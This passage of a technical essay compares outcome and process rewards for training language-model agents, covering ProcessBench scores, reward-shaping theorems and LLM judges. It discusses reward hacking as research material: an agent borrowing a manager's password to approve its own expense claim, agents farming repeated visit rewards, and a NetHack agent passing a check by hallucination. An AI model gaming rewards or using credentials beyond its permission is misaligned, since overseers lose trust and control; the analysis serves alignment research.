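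Agents are closer to the second case, because a run can fail when the agent omits something necessary, leaving no single wrong action to identify. On a benchmark of agent trajectories, TIPS raised the same model's accuracy at finding the first error only from 43.7% to 49.1%. In mathematics, too, one weaker model kept improving at judging final answers while its step labels got worse, probably because it had learned a shortcut.

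These results show that training on outcomes can improve a model's judgement of steps, but the standard for a good step came from the prompt, which defined a correct paragraph as one that "remains logically valid given the previous paragraphs". Without training, the model already applied that standard well enough to score 60.3. When Fan and colleagues asked a sister model for labels without written reasoning, training improved its score by 0.7 points instead of 13.9.

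### How well the labels locate mistakes

The next table shows average ProcessBench scores from Fan and colleagues, and the scores on the easiest and hardest of the four problem groups.

| Source of the step scores | Reward model | Grade-school problems | Hardest problems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human step labels | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Monte Carlo labels | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
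| Monte Carlo labels, noise reduced | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 81.3 | 45.0 | 61.7 |
| Implicit rewards | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 56.8 | 34.0 | 41.5 |
| No training, only a prompt | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 64.8 | 58.1 | 63.8 |
| TIPS | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 84.6 | 69.0 | 77.7 |

The top two rows are the fairest comparison of human and Monte Carlo labels, since both reward models come from the same base model. They score almost equally on grade-school problems. On the hardest problems, the model trained on human labels scores 44.3 and the one trained on Monte Carlo labels only 7.7. A score that low means the model is right about fewer than 8% of the faulty solutions or fewer than 8% of the sound ones. It probably fails on the faulty ones, because its training labels count a step as correct if any completion succeeds. The model trained on noise-reduced labels from the method in *SCAN* does much better, but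 its base model is newer and scores slightly higher when only prompted.

An earlier comparison, in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), put two sets of step labels on the same 860,000 solutions. One set came from sampled completions (Monte Carlo labels) and the other from a large language model that judged whether each step was correct. The AI judge's labels generalised better to hard problems. On ProcessBench, human labels gave the best results with the least data, followed by the AI judge's labels, while Monte Carlo labels came last despite the largest dataset. The reward model trained on the AI judge's labels passed between 94.8% and 99.0% of the sound solutions, depending on the difficulty, but still located the first error in only 22.3% to 44.0% of the faulty ones.

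These findings seem to conflict with those of Luo and colleagues, whose Monte Carlo labels beat PRM800K. But Luo and colleagues used their reward model to pick right answers, which suits Monte Carlo labels because they measure the chance of a right answer, while ProcessBench tests whether a model can find a mistake. A model trained on labels made from outcomes can do well at one task and badly at the other, which suggests that these labels don't contain the same information as a reader's judgements.

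### What Jia, Rakhlin and Xie proved

There is nevertheless a precise sense in which final rewards are enough. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compare two ways of recording the same H-step trajectories:

Process data: s_1, a_1, r_1, …, s_H, a_H, r_H

Outcome data: s_1, a_1, …, s_H, a_H, R, where R = r_1 + … + r_H

In both cases the learner has a fixed dataset and wants a policy with a high total reward. With outcome data, the learner can fit a function that assigns a number to each state-action pair so that the sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible. It can then use the fitted numbers in place of the missing step rewards and run any algorithm designed for process data.

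A two-step example shows why this can work. An agent first does A or B, which both lead to the same situation, and then does C or D. The recorded total rewards are 1.0 for A then C, 0.6 for A then D, and 0.7 for B then C. So C must be worth 0.4 more than D. The learner can then work out that B then D, which nobody has tried, would earn 0.3.

The learner still can't determine the reward for A. A reward of 0.3 for A and 0.7 for C fits the data, and so does 0.6 for A and 0.4 for C, provided the rewards for B and D shift to match. Both assignments give every complete trajectory the same total, so the choice of policy is unaffected. The theorem therefore concerns the value of policies, not the recovery of individual step rewards.

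The theorem bounds the error in a policy's estimated total reward. Write J(π) for the true expected total of policy π and Ĵ(π) for the expected total under the fitted rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor,

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ H^(3/2) · √( C · log(|𝓡|/δ) / n )

where n is the number of trajectories and |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one. For a given accuracy, doubling the number of steps may require eight times as many trajectories. That is polynomial growth in H, which theorists count as mild because the alternative they feared was exponential.

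C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, across all steps, states and actions, of how often the new policy would reach a state and take a given action there to how often this happens in the data. The data must therefore contain reasonably many examples of each action the new policy will take in each state it reaches, but not of its complete trajectories. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two possible actions each, the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier actions, and the data come from random choices. A policy that always takes the first action has C = 2, because the data contain that action half the time at every step, even though only about one in a million random trajectories matches the policy's complete trajectory.

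C is sufficient, which is surprising because large errors in the fitted step rewards could cancel within every recorded trajectory and reappear when a new policy combines the steps differently. The proof rules this out for states that appear often in the data. Many different beginnings lead to such a state, and many different endings follow it. If the errors before or after the state varied much from one trajectory to another, they could not cancel in every combination.

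This argument depends on trajectories sharing states, which almost never happens in written reasoning, because the state is the whole text so far and only one route leads to it. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge that for language models whose actions are single tokens, covering every state and action essentially means covering every complete trajectory, and C can become exponentially large. The comparison with process data still holds, since the usual guarantees for step rewards also depend on C, but both guarantees are weak when C is that large. The theorem therefore fits robots and games better than the mathematics experiments that prompted it.

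They conclude that any advantage of process supervision in experiments probably comes from shortcomings of the algorithms rather than missing information. That conclusion is reasonable for data in which R is the sum of the true step rewards, but it has little bearing on the ProcessBench results, where the aim is to find mistakes.

### When results are not enough

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, shows the limits of this equivalence by calculating how much data a learner needs when only total rewards are recorded. To reach an error of ε on a task with H steps, a learner needs on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories with outcome data, whereas the known lower bound for process data is H³/ε². No algorithm can avoid the extra factor of H, which could mean 50 times as much data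 for a 50-step task. Preferences between whole trajectories are almost as good as totals, apart from constants that depend on how reliably the judge chooses the better trajectory.

The result no longer holds if success requires every step to succeed, so that the final reward is the product of the step rewards, not their sum. Ren and Xie prove that a learner may then need about 2^H trajectories, even if C is at most 2. The problem resembles a combination lock with 20 two-way switches. A random attempt has about a one in a million chance of opening it, and a failed attempt doesn't show which switches were wrong. Their bound implies that, in the worst case, a learner needs over 260,000 attempts before its expected success rate is within one eighth of the best possible. With feedback on each switch, a few attempts would be enough.

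This product becomes a sum again if the state also records whether any switch has been wrong so far and the whole reward is given at the end. But random data would almost never reach the last switch without an error, so C would become about a million and the theorem would not help.

Mathematical proofs have the same structure if a proof counts as correct only when every line is correct. Lightman and colleagues also scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. Step labels could therefore help far more with long proofs than the theorem for sums suggests, at least when a model rarely produces a correct one by chance.

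*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that gather their own data. If a single data distribution could cover everything the candidate policies might do, learning from final rewards again takes only about H times as much experience as learning from step rewards. But the paper also constructs a family of two-step tasks, described by d numbers, in which the experience needed grows as d² with step rewards and exponentially in d with final rewards. Even a very short task can therefore be infeasible to learn without step rewards, if learning depends on the particular form of the reward function.

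### Advantages and Q-functions

A learner that can sample completions, and not just use a fixed dataset, can estimate the value of any step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that the advantage function of any reference policy μ is a sound step reward, meaning that the policy with the highest total advantage also has the highest total true reward. The Q-function doesn't have this property, although Monte Carlo labels estimate the Q-function when the only reward comes at the end.

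Their counterexample has two steps. An agent starts at a and moves to b or c, earning nothing. Its two possible actions then earn 1 and 0 at b, or 2/3 and 1/2 at c. The reference policy μ moves to b and always takes the worse action, so it earns 0. The table shows the total rewards for each route when the agent takes the better action at the end.

| Route | True total | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
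|---|---|---|---|
| To b, then the better action | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| To c, then the better action | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

An agent trained on Q-values chooses c and loses a third of the reward it could have had. The Q-value of moving to c already includes the 1/2 that μ would earn there, and the next step then counts the reward at c again. Advantages avoid the double counting because each one subtracts the value that the agent already had. Averaged over the policy's trajectories, they add up to

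J(π) − J(μ)

and since J(μ) is the same for every π, maximising the sum also maximises J(π).

This works only if training sums the advantages over the whole trajectory. The advantage of the first move alone is 1/2 for c and 0 for b, because μ would not use the opportunity at b. A sound reward can still be unhelpful. If μ almost never solves a problem, nearly every step has an advantage of about 0, and the agent learns little until it happens to succeed. Luo and colleagues left out problems that were too hard or too easy for their model, partly because labels on them are unreliable.

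The warning about Q-functions applies beyond mathematics. A policy that has reached the right answer and keeps repeating "the answer is 10" earns another 1 for each repetition if the reward is the raw Monte Carlo score, but 0 if the reward is the advantage. Klissarov and colleagues used preference-derived scores directly as rewards and found that these scores resembled a value function, so similar double counting could affect their agents.

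### The pens problem again

The three lines of the faulty solution to the pens problem had advantages of −0.6, +0.8 and 0. For comparison, suppose that in a correct solution the chance of finishing correctly starts at 0.8 and is 0.95, 1 and 1 after the first, second and third lines.

| | Faulty solution | Advantage | Correct solution | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | 3 × 4 = 14 | −0.6 | 3 × 4 = 12 | +0.15 |
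| Line 2 | 14 − 4 = 10 | +0.8 | 12 − 2 = 10 | +0.05 |
| Line 3 | the answer is 10 | 0 | the answer is 10 | 0 |
| Total | | +0.2 | | +0.2 |

The misreading in line 2 receives the largest reward in the table, 16 times as much as the correct subtraction. Both totals are 0.2 because the intermediate values cancel, leaving only the final result minus the starting chance. Any solution that ends in the right answer would total 0.2, whatever its lines contain.

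This is consistent with the theorem. Advantages favour policies that reach the right answer more often, and they heavily penalise the mistake in line 1. A model that learns to avoid that mistake will seldom reach a point where misreading the problem helps it get the right answer. In mathematics, where errors rarely cancel, rewarding each step for its effect on the final answer therefore comes close to rewarding good steps.

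But the theorem doesn't help someone who wants to reward sound reasoning for its own sake. If every correct line were worth 1, the true total would be 3 for the correct solution and 0 for the faulty one. Outcome data, as Jia, Rakhlin and Xie define it, would record these totals. A program that checks the answer records 1 for both solutions, so no number of such checks can distinguish them. Step rewards computed from a final measure also lack any information that measure leaves out.

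The omission matters more when bad steps reliably improve the measured result. In NetHack, eating the yellow mold had a high advantage for an agent that could pass the Oracle check while hallucinating. This is also why Farquhar and colleagues exclude Monte Carlo labels from their form of process-based feedback.

Some researchers combine results with judgements of steps instead of replacing one with the other. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, train a model to estimate two probabilities for each step: α_t, that it breaks a valid solution, and β_t, that it repairs an invalid one. If p_t is the probability that the solution is valid after step t, then

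p_t = p_(t−1) (1 − α_t) + (1 − p_(t−1)) β_t

Human labels from PRM800K train p_t at intermediate steps, and labels on final answers train it at the end. On the faulty pens solution, a human label would push p_1 towards 0, while the correct answer would push the last p towards 1. The model can fit both most easily by raising β_2 and treating the misreading as a repair. Gan and colleagues train on final-answer labels that others had already filtered with an AI judge, which leaves fewer cases where the answer and the reasoning disagree.

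## Does scoring a state judge the step that led to it?

Annotators in the mathematics experiments marked steps, while the language model in Motif compared states. In written reasoning, judging a step and judging a state are almost the same, because the state is the problem plus every line so far. Anyone who scores the state can see the latest line, and can tell what it changed by comparing the state with and without it.

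Scoring the whole text is still not quite the same as scoring its last line. All three states in the faulty pens solution get a correctness score of 0, so finding the first mistake requires comparing each score with the one before it, although the text contains everything needed for that comparison.

### Two routes to one screen

A game screen or a web page usually contains little information about the steps that led to it. Suppose an office agent has to get an expense claim approved. It can send the claim to a manager and wait, or it can find the manager's password in a shared document, log in as the manager and approve the claim itself. Both routes end on a page that reads "Claim approved". A reward model whose only input is that page must give both routes the same score, no matter how good the judge was or how many comparisons were used to train the model.

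Part of the trouble is that the page shows only part of the state, since the company's server has a record of who pressed the button. But even complete knowledge of the state is not always enough to tell how it was reached. Two chess games can arrive at the same position, one through sound play and the other through two blunders that cancelled out, as the errors in the pens problem did.

A state's score is an even less reliable measure of the step that led to it when chance affects the result. Adding a line to a solution always produces the same next state, but buying a lottery ticket may or may not make an agent rich. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use the ticket as an example of a bad decision with a lucky result. The winner's state deserves a high score even though buying the ticket was a mistake.

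Knox and colleagues propose that when people compare short clips of behaviour, they prefer the clip with less *regret*, which measures how far each action falls short of the best one available. The usual assumption is that people prefer the clip that collects more reward. One example compares two clips. In the first, a fast car heads for a brick wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In the second, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The first car has collected more reward, because nothing bad has happened to it yet, but the second was driven better. When Knox and colleagues asked people to compare clips from a grid world, regret predicted the choices better than summed reward did. These results come from people, so they don't show whether language models judge in the same way.

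### What sequences of observations add

A judge who sees a sequence of screens from the run instead of one can recover some of the missing information. For the expense claim, the sequence would reveal the borrowed password only if it included the login page. The offending step may come long before the page that earns the reward.

Klissarov and colleagues also showed Llama sequences of NetHack observations without the actions between them. A judge would have to infer those actions, which the researchers found language models do poorly. Even if the judge notices a problem, a preference between two sequences doesn't identify the step that caused it.

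Another option is to add the relevant history to the state. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on a well-known paper about rewards, describes a grid where an agent must collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. The state records how many flags it has, n, as well as its position. With t as the estimated number of steps to reach the goal directly from the start, the flag count brings the score closer to zero:

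Φ(s) = −t (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

If t is 20, the same square scores −14 with one flag and −6 with three. This works well when the designer knows in advance which part of the history matters, but few designers would think to include a variable that records whose password the agent was using.

The most direct remedy is to show the judge the actions. *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that reads a log in which each line contains an action and the observation that followed. For each step, the judge estimates the probability that the step made progress, given the task and everything earlier in the log. This is a judgement of steps, but a judge asked only about progress might well approve of logging in as the manager. Once the log is complete, the remaining problem is what the judge is asked about each step.

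### Three ways to turn a score into a reward

Write Φ(s) for the score of state s, and s′ for the state that an action leads to. Researchers can use the score in three ways:

- **Reward every visit.** The agent receives Φ(s′) each time it arrives at s′, and training adds up these rewards over the run. Klissarov and colleagues used their scores this way, apart from the repeat count in NetHack.
- **Reward the change.** The agent receives γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so it earns something only when the score improves. The name for this is *potential-based shaping*, and Φ is the *potential*. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts it with "direct" shaping, which rewards the score itself.
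- **Reward one action alone.** The agent receives Φ(s′), but training credits only the action that led directly to s′. This is myopic optimisation.

A small version of the key-and-door task shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the score is 0 at the start, 0.4 once the agent has the key, 0.7 once the door is open, and 1 at the goal, where the episode ends. Each stage takes one move, and there is no discounting.

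If every visit earns the score, the direct route earns a total of 0.4 + 0.7 + 1 = 2.1. An agent that waits 50 steps at the open door before walking through earns an extra 50 × 0.7 = 35. The agent does best by staying away from the goal, even though the goal has the highest score. Discounting doesn't fix this unless γ is below 0.3, because waiting one more step earns 0.7 now and delays the final 1 by only one step.

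Motif's repeat count removes most of the profit. With each reward divided by the cube of the visit count, all visits to the open door together can never pay more than

0.7 × (1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + …) ≈ 0.84

so waiting adds at most 0.14. But the cap applies to each observation separately. If the agent can tour ten more rooms with the key in hand, and each new view scores 0.4, the tour adds 4, nearly twice what the direct route pays.

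If the reward is the change in score, the direct route earns 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1. Waiting at the door earns nothing. Dropping the key loses 0.4 and picking it up again regains it, so every route to the goal earns a total of exactly 1.

An agent that learns from one action at a time doesn't wait at the open door either. Waiting leads to a score of 0.7 and walking through leads to 1, and later rewards don't affect the comparison.

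### The theorem of 1999

Researchers ran into the waiting problem well before language models did the scoring. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, each move has a reward of −1, and a move in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. One move forward and one back then earn 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat the pair to keep gaining reward. If the move back also loses 3, the pair totals −2, the same as without the bonus.

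Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this correction works in general. Let R be the task's own reward and Φ any function of the state. Replace R with

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The old and new rewards then have the same optimal policies. A bonus of any other form can change the optimal policy, unless one assumes more about the task.

The proof rests on a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Over a run from s_0 to s_N, each score in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves

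shaped total = task total + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

The last term is the same whatever the agent does, because it depends only on the start. The conditions of the theorem are there to deal with the middle term:

- If the task never ends, γ must be below 1 and Φ must be bounded, so that the middle term shrinks to nothing.
- If episodes end, Φ must be 0 in the state where they end.
- If there is no discounting, every policy must also reach an end state eventually.

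The condition on end states matters because shaping subtracts each state's score at the next step, and an end state has no next step, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two exits. One gives a reward of 100 and has a score of 10, while the other gives no reward and has a score of 1,000. From a start with score 0 and γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are 109 and 900, so the agent takes the exit that gives no reward. A time limit causes the same problem, because whatever state the agent is in when time runs out becomes an end state.

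The theorem allows the judge to change its scores during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews a 2012 extension in which each step subtracts the old state's score at the time of departure and adds the new state's score at the time of arrival. But the guarantee covers only a term added to a task reward. It doesn't cover learned rewards that replace the task reward, which Bahrpeyma classes separately.

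The key-and-door example violated the end-state rule because the goal had a score of 1. The table compares the totals and includes a column for an agent whose episode ends as soon as it opens the door.

| Reward | Direct route | 50-step wait, then goal | Ends at the open door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on every visit | 2.1 | 37.1 | 1.1 |
| The same, divided by the cube of the visit count | 2.1 | 2.24 | 1.1 |
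| Change in score | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Change in score with 0 at the end, plus 1 for the goal | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the third row, the total reward is the last state's score minus the first state's. An agent rewarded only for changes in score is therefore maximising the judge's score for the final state. This is an outcome reward spread across the steps, with a language model's score in place of an answer key.

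The bottom row follows the theorem, and the shaping there adds nothing to the total. Without the reward of 1 for reaching the goal, every run would earn 0 and the agent would have nothing to learn. In their 2024 experiments, Klissarov and colleagues trained agents on preference-derived scores without a task reward, so potential-based shaping in its guaranteed form could not have trained those agents.

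Shaping helps because it rewards the agent early. The agent earns 0.4 when it first picks up the key, perhaps long before it first reaches the goal. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one that starts with Φ as its initial estimate of future reward. Bahrpeyma cautions that this holds for learners that keep a table of values, but not automatically for neural networks. Still, it helps to think of the score as a first guess that experience can correct.

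Some researchers find the guarantee too restrictive. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if only reaching the goal is rewarded and end states score 0, every run that misses the goal has the same return, however close it came. Its method allows nonzero scores for end states, giving up the guarantee to speed up learning.

A more basic objection is that potential-based shaping doesn't work for process supervision that is meant to rule out some steps. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the proof to potentials that depend on the whole history of states. Suppose a judge reads everything the office agent has done, and gives a score of 0.5 after an honest request and 0.1 after the login with the borrowed password. The task pays 1 for an approved claim. The honest route earns 0.5, then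 −0.5 + 1, and the dishonest one earns 0.1, then −0.1 + 1, so both total 1. By the theorem, the judge's disapproval doesn't change which policies are best.

### Where zero lies

Rewarding every visit also causes a problem because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point. Subtracting 1 from each key-and-door score gives −1, −0.6, −0.3 and 0, which fit the judge's preferences exactly as well as before. If every visit earns the score, the direct route now earns a total of −0.9. An agent that can quit before its first move, say by closing the web page, does better because it earns 0. Adding 1 to each original score instead encourages the agent to stay, since each step of waiting at the door earns 1.7.

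Comparing two sequences of the same length can't show whether a constant has been added to every step's reward, because the constant changes both totals equally. Knox and colleagues proved in 2022 that preferences based on summed reward may fail to identify a suitable reward function when runs from the same state can differ in length.

Motif's hand-set cut-off at the median means that playing longer can add reward but never reduce it. This may partly explain why Motif's agents lived longer than those trained on the game score, though nobody has separated its effect from that of Llama's preferences.

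The constant is harmless in the other two uses. In the example, −0.6 − (−1) is still 0.4, so the changes in score are the same as before. If an agent chooses one action by the score of the next state, subtracting 1 from every option does not change their order, as long as every option receives a score.

The size of the differences is also less meaningful than it looks, and it would take luck to get scores as tidy as 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. A Bradley–Terry difference measures how consistently the judge prefers one item to another. If Llama prefers holding the key to not holding it 99% of the time, the fitted difference is about 4.6, whether the key raises the chance of success by half or by a hundredth. Obvious progress therefore gets a larger reward than progress that is important but subtle.

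### A value estimate, a shaping term or a judgement of a step

When an agent receives a preference-derived score every time it visits a state, an estimate of value is being used as a reward. Adding up these estimates double-counts future reward, as adding up Q-values would, which is why an agent standing at the open door gets such a high total reward. The agent is credited for being in a promising state, and a step counts only through the states it leads to.

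As a shaping term, the score comes closer to judging steps, and how close depends on how accurate it is. Suppose Φ equals V*, the value function of the best possible policy. The task reward plus the change in score is then, on average,

r + γV*(s′) − V*(s) = A*(s, a)

which is the advantage of the action under optimal play. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, point out that an agent with this reward needs no foresight at all, since the best action is always the one with the highest immediate reward.

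Such a reward can only penalize, because the best action earns 0 and any other earns less. A perfect player always gets from the start to the goal, so with no discounting V* is 1 at every step. Picking up the key earns 0, and throwing it down a well earns −1. The mathematics annotators did something similar when they looked for the first mistake, but here a mistake is any action that lowers the chance of success. Scores of 0, 0.4 and 0.7 instead describe a player who may well fail, and they reward progress.

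Knox and colleagues suspect that many scores fitted to human preferences are already advantages, because people were judging decisions when researchers assumed they were adding up rewards. Using an exact advantage as a reward does no harm, but using an estimate can if it scores some action in a state above 0. For example, if every estimate is 0.02 too high, an agent gets 0.02 per step for repeating a loop of actions whose true advantage is 0. Preferences can't determine whether such a constant has been added to the scores. In Knox and colleagues' analysis, the damage depends on how much reward such loops give.

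A score used to reward a single action judges that step by its result. The advantages of two actions from the same state, *A*(s, a) and *A*(s, b), both subtract that state's value, so it cancels when they are compared. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) shows this for pairs of clips with the same start. If both actions have deterministic results and no immediate reward, and there is no discounting, their advantages differ by V(s′_a) − V(s′_b), so ranking the next states ranks the actions. Knox and colleagues interpret the training of chat assistants in this way. Developers typically reward each reply by itself, as if the discount factor γ were 0, which is reasonable if the reply's score is an advantage that already accounts for the rest of the conversation.

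Used this way, a judge's scores can change what the agent learns, because later steps don't cancel them. If the judge notices the borrowed password and objects, the penalty stands. This can do harm when the score is a poor forecast. Fan, Zheng and colleagues add their step scores to training in this way, and state that the method isn't potential-based shaping and can change the policy that training produces. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, an untrained agent mostly buys the wrong product, so its purchases scored low while its searches scored high. Comparing every step with the average of all steps taught the agent to browse more and buy less, although it could complete the task only by buying something. They fixed this by comparing purchases with other purchases and searches with other searches, and used only the reward for the final result to train the choice between buying and searching.

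## What the AI judge sees and how far ahead training looks

A judge that reads the agent's actions can at least detect a borrowed password. Fan, Zheng and colleagues use such a judge and call it a "general-purpose process reward model". It is a good test case because it combines features that the four views of process supervision treat very differently.

### One question for every step

The judge is Jev 1.13, a commercial "decision model" that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities instead of text. The researchers used it unmodified and gave it no step labels. The agent is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It learned two text-based tasks. In ALFWorld, it has up to 50 steps to do a household chore, such as putting a hot cup in a cabinet. In WebShop, it has up to 15 steps to buy a product that fits an instruction.

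The researchers started from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way of training language models on final results. The agent attempts each task eight times, and every step of attempt i gets the same advantage:

A_i = (R_i − average R) / (standard deviation of R)

Here R_i is the result of the attempt. If four of the eight attempts succeed, every step in those four gets about +1 and every step in the other four gets about −1, no matter how useful the step was. If all eight fail, the agent learns nothing about the task from the results. In the first round of training, this happened on 9 of 16 household tasks and 14 of 16 shopping tasks.

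Fan and colleagues add a second term. After each attempt, the judge reads the complete log and gives a probability p that each step made progress. The credit for the step is

c = (p − μ) / max(σ, 0.1)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of p over all steps of the eight attempts. The agent then trains on A + wc, where w is a fixed weight. For example, if the mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation 0.2, a step with p = 0.45 gets a credit of 1.5. The floor of 0.1 prevents tiny differences from turning into large credits when the judge scores every step about the same.

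This credit separates useful steps from useless ones even when every attempt fails. On the nine household tasks where no attempt succeeded, the agent went somewhere new or opened or handled an object in 21% of its steps. Those steps made up 93% of the tenth of steps that received the most credit.

| Task | Success with GRPO | With the judge's credit added |
|---|---|---|
| Household, rooms seen in training | 66.3% | 90.0% |
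| Household, new rooms | 63.7% | 92.9% |
| Shopping | 59.1% | 72.2% |

The household figures are averages over three training runs for each method. The shopping figures need more caution because most of the test instructions also occur in training. On instructions the agent had never trained on, success rose from 69.2% to 77.0%, with one run for each method.

The researchers also tested whether any step reward would work. They replaced the judge with a rule that gave 1 to every valid action that had an effect and did not repeat an earlier step, and 0 to all others. After 60 rounds, the agent's success rate on household tasks in familiar rooms was 11.4% with the rule, 37.1% with no step reward and 72.1% with the judge. Under the rule, the agent learned to look around and check what it was carrying, which earned reward but did not advance the task. Each result comes from a single run, but the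 differences are large.

### Browsing instead of buying

In WebShop, this first form of the credit strongly discouraged buying. In the first round of training, purchases scored 0.08 on average, compared with 0.46 for searches and 0.20 for all steps. If the standard deviation were 0.25, an average search would get a credit of +1.04 and an average purchase would get −0.48. Each judgement may be fair, since a sensible search makes progress and buying the wrong lamp doesn't. Yet in a pilot run, purchases fell from 39 to 23 out of 128 attempts within three rounds.

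The scores measure progress, not the probability that the agent will finish the task. A search with a score of 0.46 does not give the agent a 46% chance of finishing, and the untrained agent completed only 4.4% of shopping tasks. An agent that maximises progress one step at a time can therefore keep making progress without ever finishing the task.

The repair, which compares each step only with others of its kind, changes the formula to

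c = (p − μ_kind) / max(σ, 0.1)

An average purchase now gets a credit of 0. With the same standard deviation, a purchase that scores 0.9 gets +3.28 and one that scores 0.03 gets −0.2. Because the credits for each kind of action add up to zero, the agent can learn from them which product to buy, but not whether to buy. The researchers cut the weight w from 1 to 0.3 for this task because at 1 the agent learned to buy late.

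Whether fine-grained AI feedback counts as process supervision depends on three separate questions: whether the judge sees the result, whether training credits earlier actions with later rewards, and whether the judge is a person or an AI model.

### Whether the judge sees the result

The last line of the log shows whether the attempt succeeded. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores therefore depend on the outcome, and say that "what they add is its attribution to steps". For shopping, they also instruct the judge to treat the product as the right one to open if the purchase matched the instruction, and otherwise to work out which step went wrong.

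Showing the judge the outcome is sensible for credit assignment, because a mistake is easier to find when you know there is one. But it also means the judge scores each step already knowing the result, like a manager who scores each business decision after reading the annual accounts.

The judge's scores reflect more than the result of an attempt. Over the first 25 rounds of one household run, the kind of step explained 39% of the variation in scores, and the result explained 7%. Actions that had no effect scored equally low in successful and failed attempts. However, an average over all steps could hide a large influence of the result on the few steps that decide an attempt. Also, unlike the shopping question, the household question doesn't tell the judge to use the result. Removing the last line of the log and training again would be a more direct test, but the published ablations don't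 include it.

The judge can also see in the log what the agent did after each step. In one ablation, the researchers pointed this out in the question and told the judge to credit moves that the agent later made use of. After 60 rounds, the success rate with this question was 72.9% in familiar rooms and 77.1% in new rooms, compared with 72.1% and 82.9% with the usual question. Each question was tested in only one run, so the results show no clear gain from hindsight.

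Showing the judge the result matters most when the result is wrong. The NetHack agent that hallucinated the Oracle passed the game's check, so a log of its run would have ended with a success. A judge given instructions like those for shopping would have had reason to credit the agent for eating the yellow mold. A judge that wasn't shown the result might also have approved, but with less reason.

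The people who labelled mathematical solutions also had some hindsight. Lightman and colleagues gave them the right final answers, and Uesato and colleagues gave them complete reference solutions. But an answer key exists before the policy writes anything, so the policy can't change it the way it can change the result of its own run, perhaps by fooling whatever measures that result. For someone worried about tampering, a judge with an answer key is much less of a problem than one who knows that the run passed its check.

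Motif is hard to classify. Llama's input did not include the actions or the game's outcome, but the messages it compared often described an action's immediate result, such as a dead newt or an open door. A strict reading of Farquhar and colleagues' rule for MONA, that approval must not depend on observed consequences, would exclude this, though Shah was willing to show an overseer the next screen.

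### Whether later rewards flow back

The judge's term is myopic by itself because each action gets credit only for its own step, which Fan and colleagues describe as training with a discount factor of zero. But they add the judge's term to GRPO's, which passes the final result back to every step of the attempt.

Suppose the office agent attempts its expense claim eight times and gets it approved in four. In one of those four, it logs in with the manager's password, and the judge gives that step a credit of −0.8. With w = 1, the login's total is +1 − 0.8 = +0.2. With w = 0.3, it is +0.76. In both cases the judge reduces the reward for the dishonest step but doesn't outweigh the reward for success, so training still makes the login more likely.

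The test-writing experiment of Farquhar and colleagues had the same weakness under ordinary training. Removing GRPO's term would make the training myopic, but the judge would still see whether each attempt succeeded. To meet MONA's conditions, Fan and colleagues would have to remove the term and also hide the outcome from the judge. The shopping agent would then need some other way to learn when to buy.

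Methods that use a process reward model (PRM) differ in how far ahead training looks. When Uesato and colleagues trained a policy against their PRM, they treated each line of a solution as a separate episode, so nothing that came later affected the choice of a line. *Math-Shepherd* also gives a reward after each line, but trains with proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that normally counts later rewards too. Motif's agents also learned to maximise reward over many steps.

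### Whether the judge is a person or a model

None of the four views requires a human judge. The 2023 comparison at OpenAI used a large reward model in place of labellers, and MONA's overseer may be an AI. *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards* (2025) lists human annotation, Monte Carlo estimates and AI judges as the three main ways to evaluate reasoning steps. It used GPT-4o to rate each step as good, neutral or bad, and a good step had to be logical, relevant and correct. If the ratings are accurate, they fit the correctness view as well as human labels do.

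AI judges cost far less than human labelers. In one household run in Fan and colleagues' experiments, the judge scored all of the roughly 480,000 steps for about $19. PRM800K, which people labeled, has less than twice as many step labels. People could not realistically read every step of every attempt while an agent trains.

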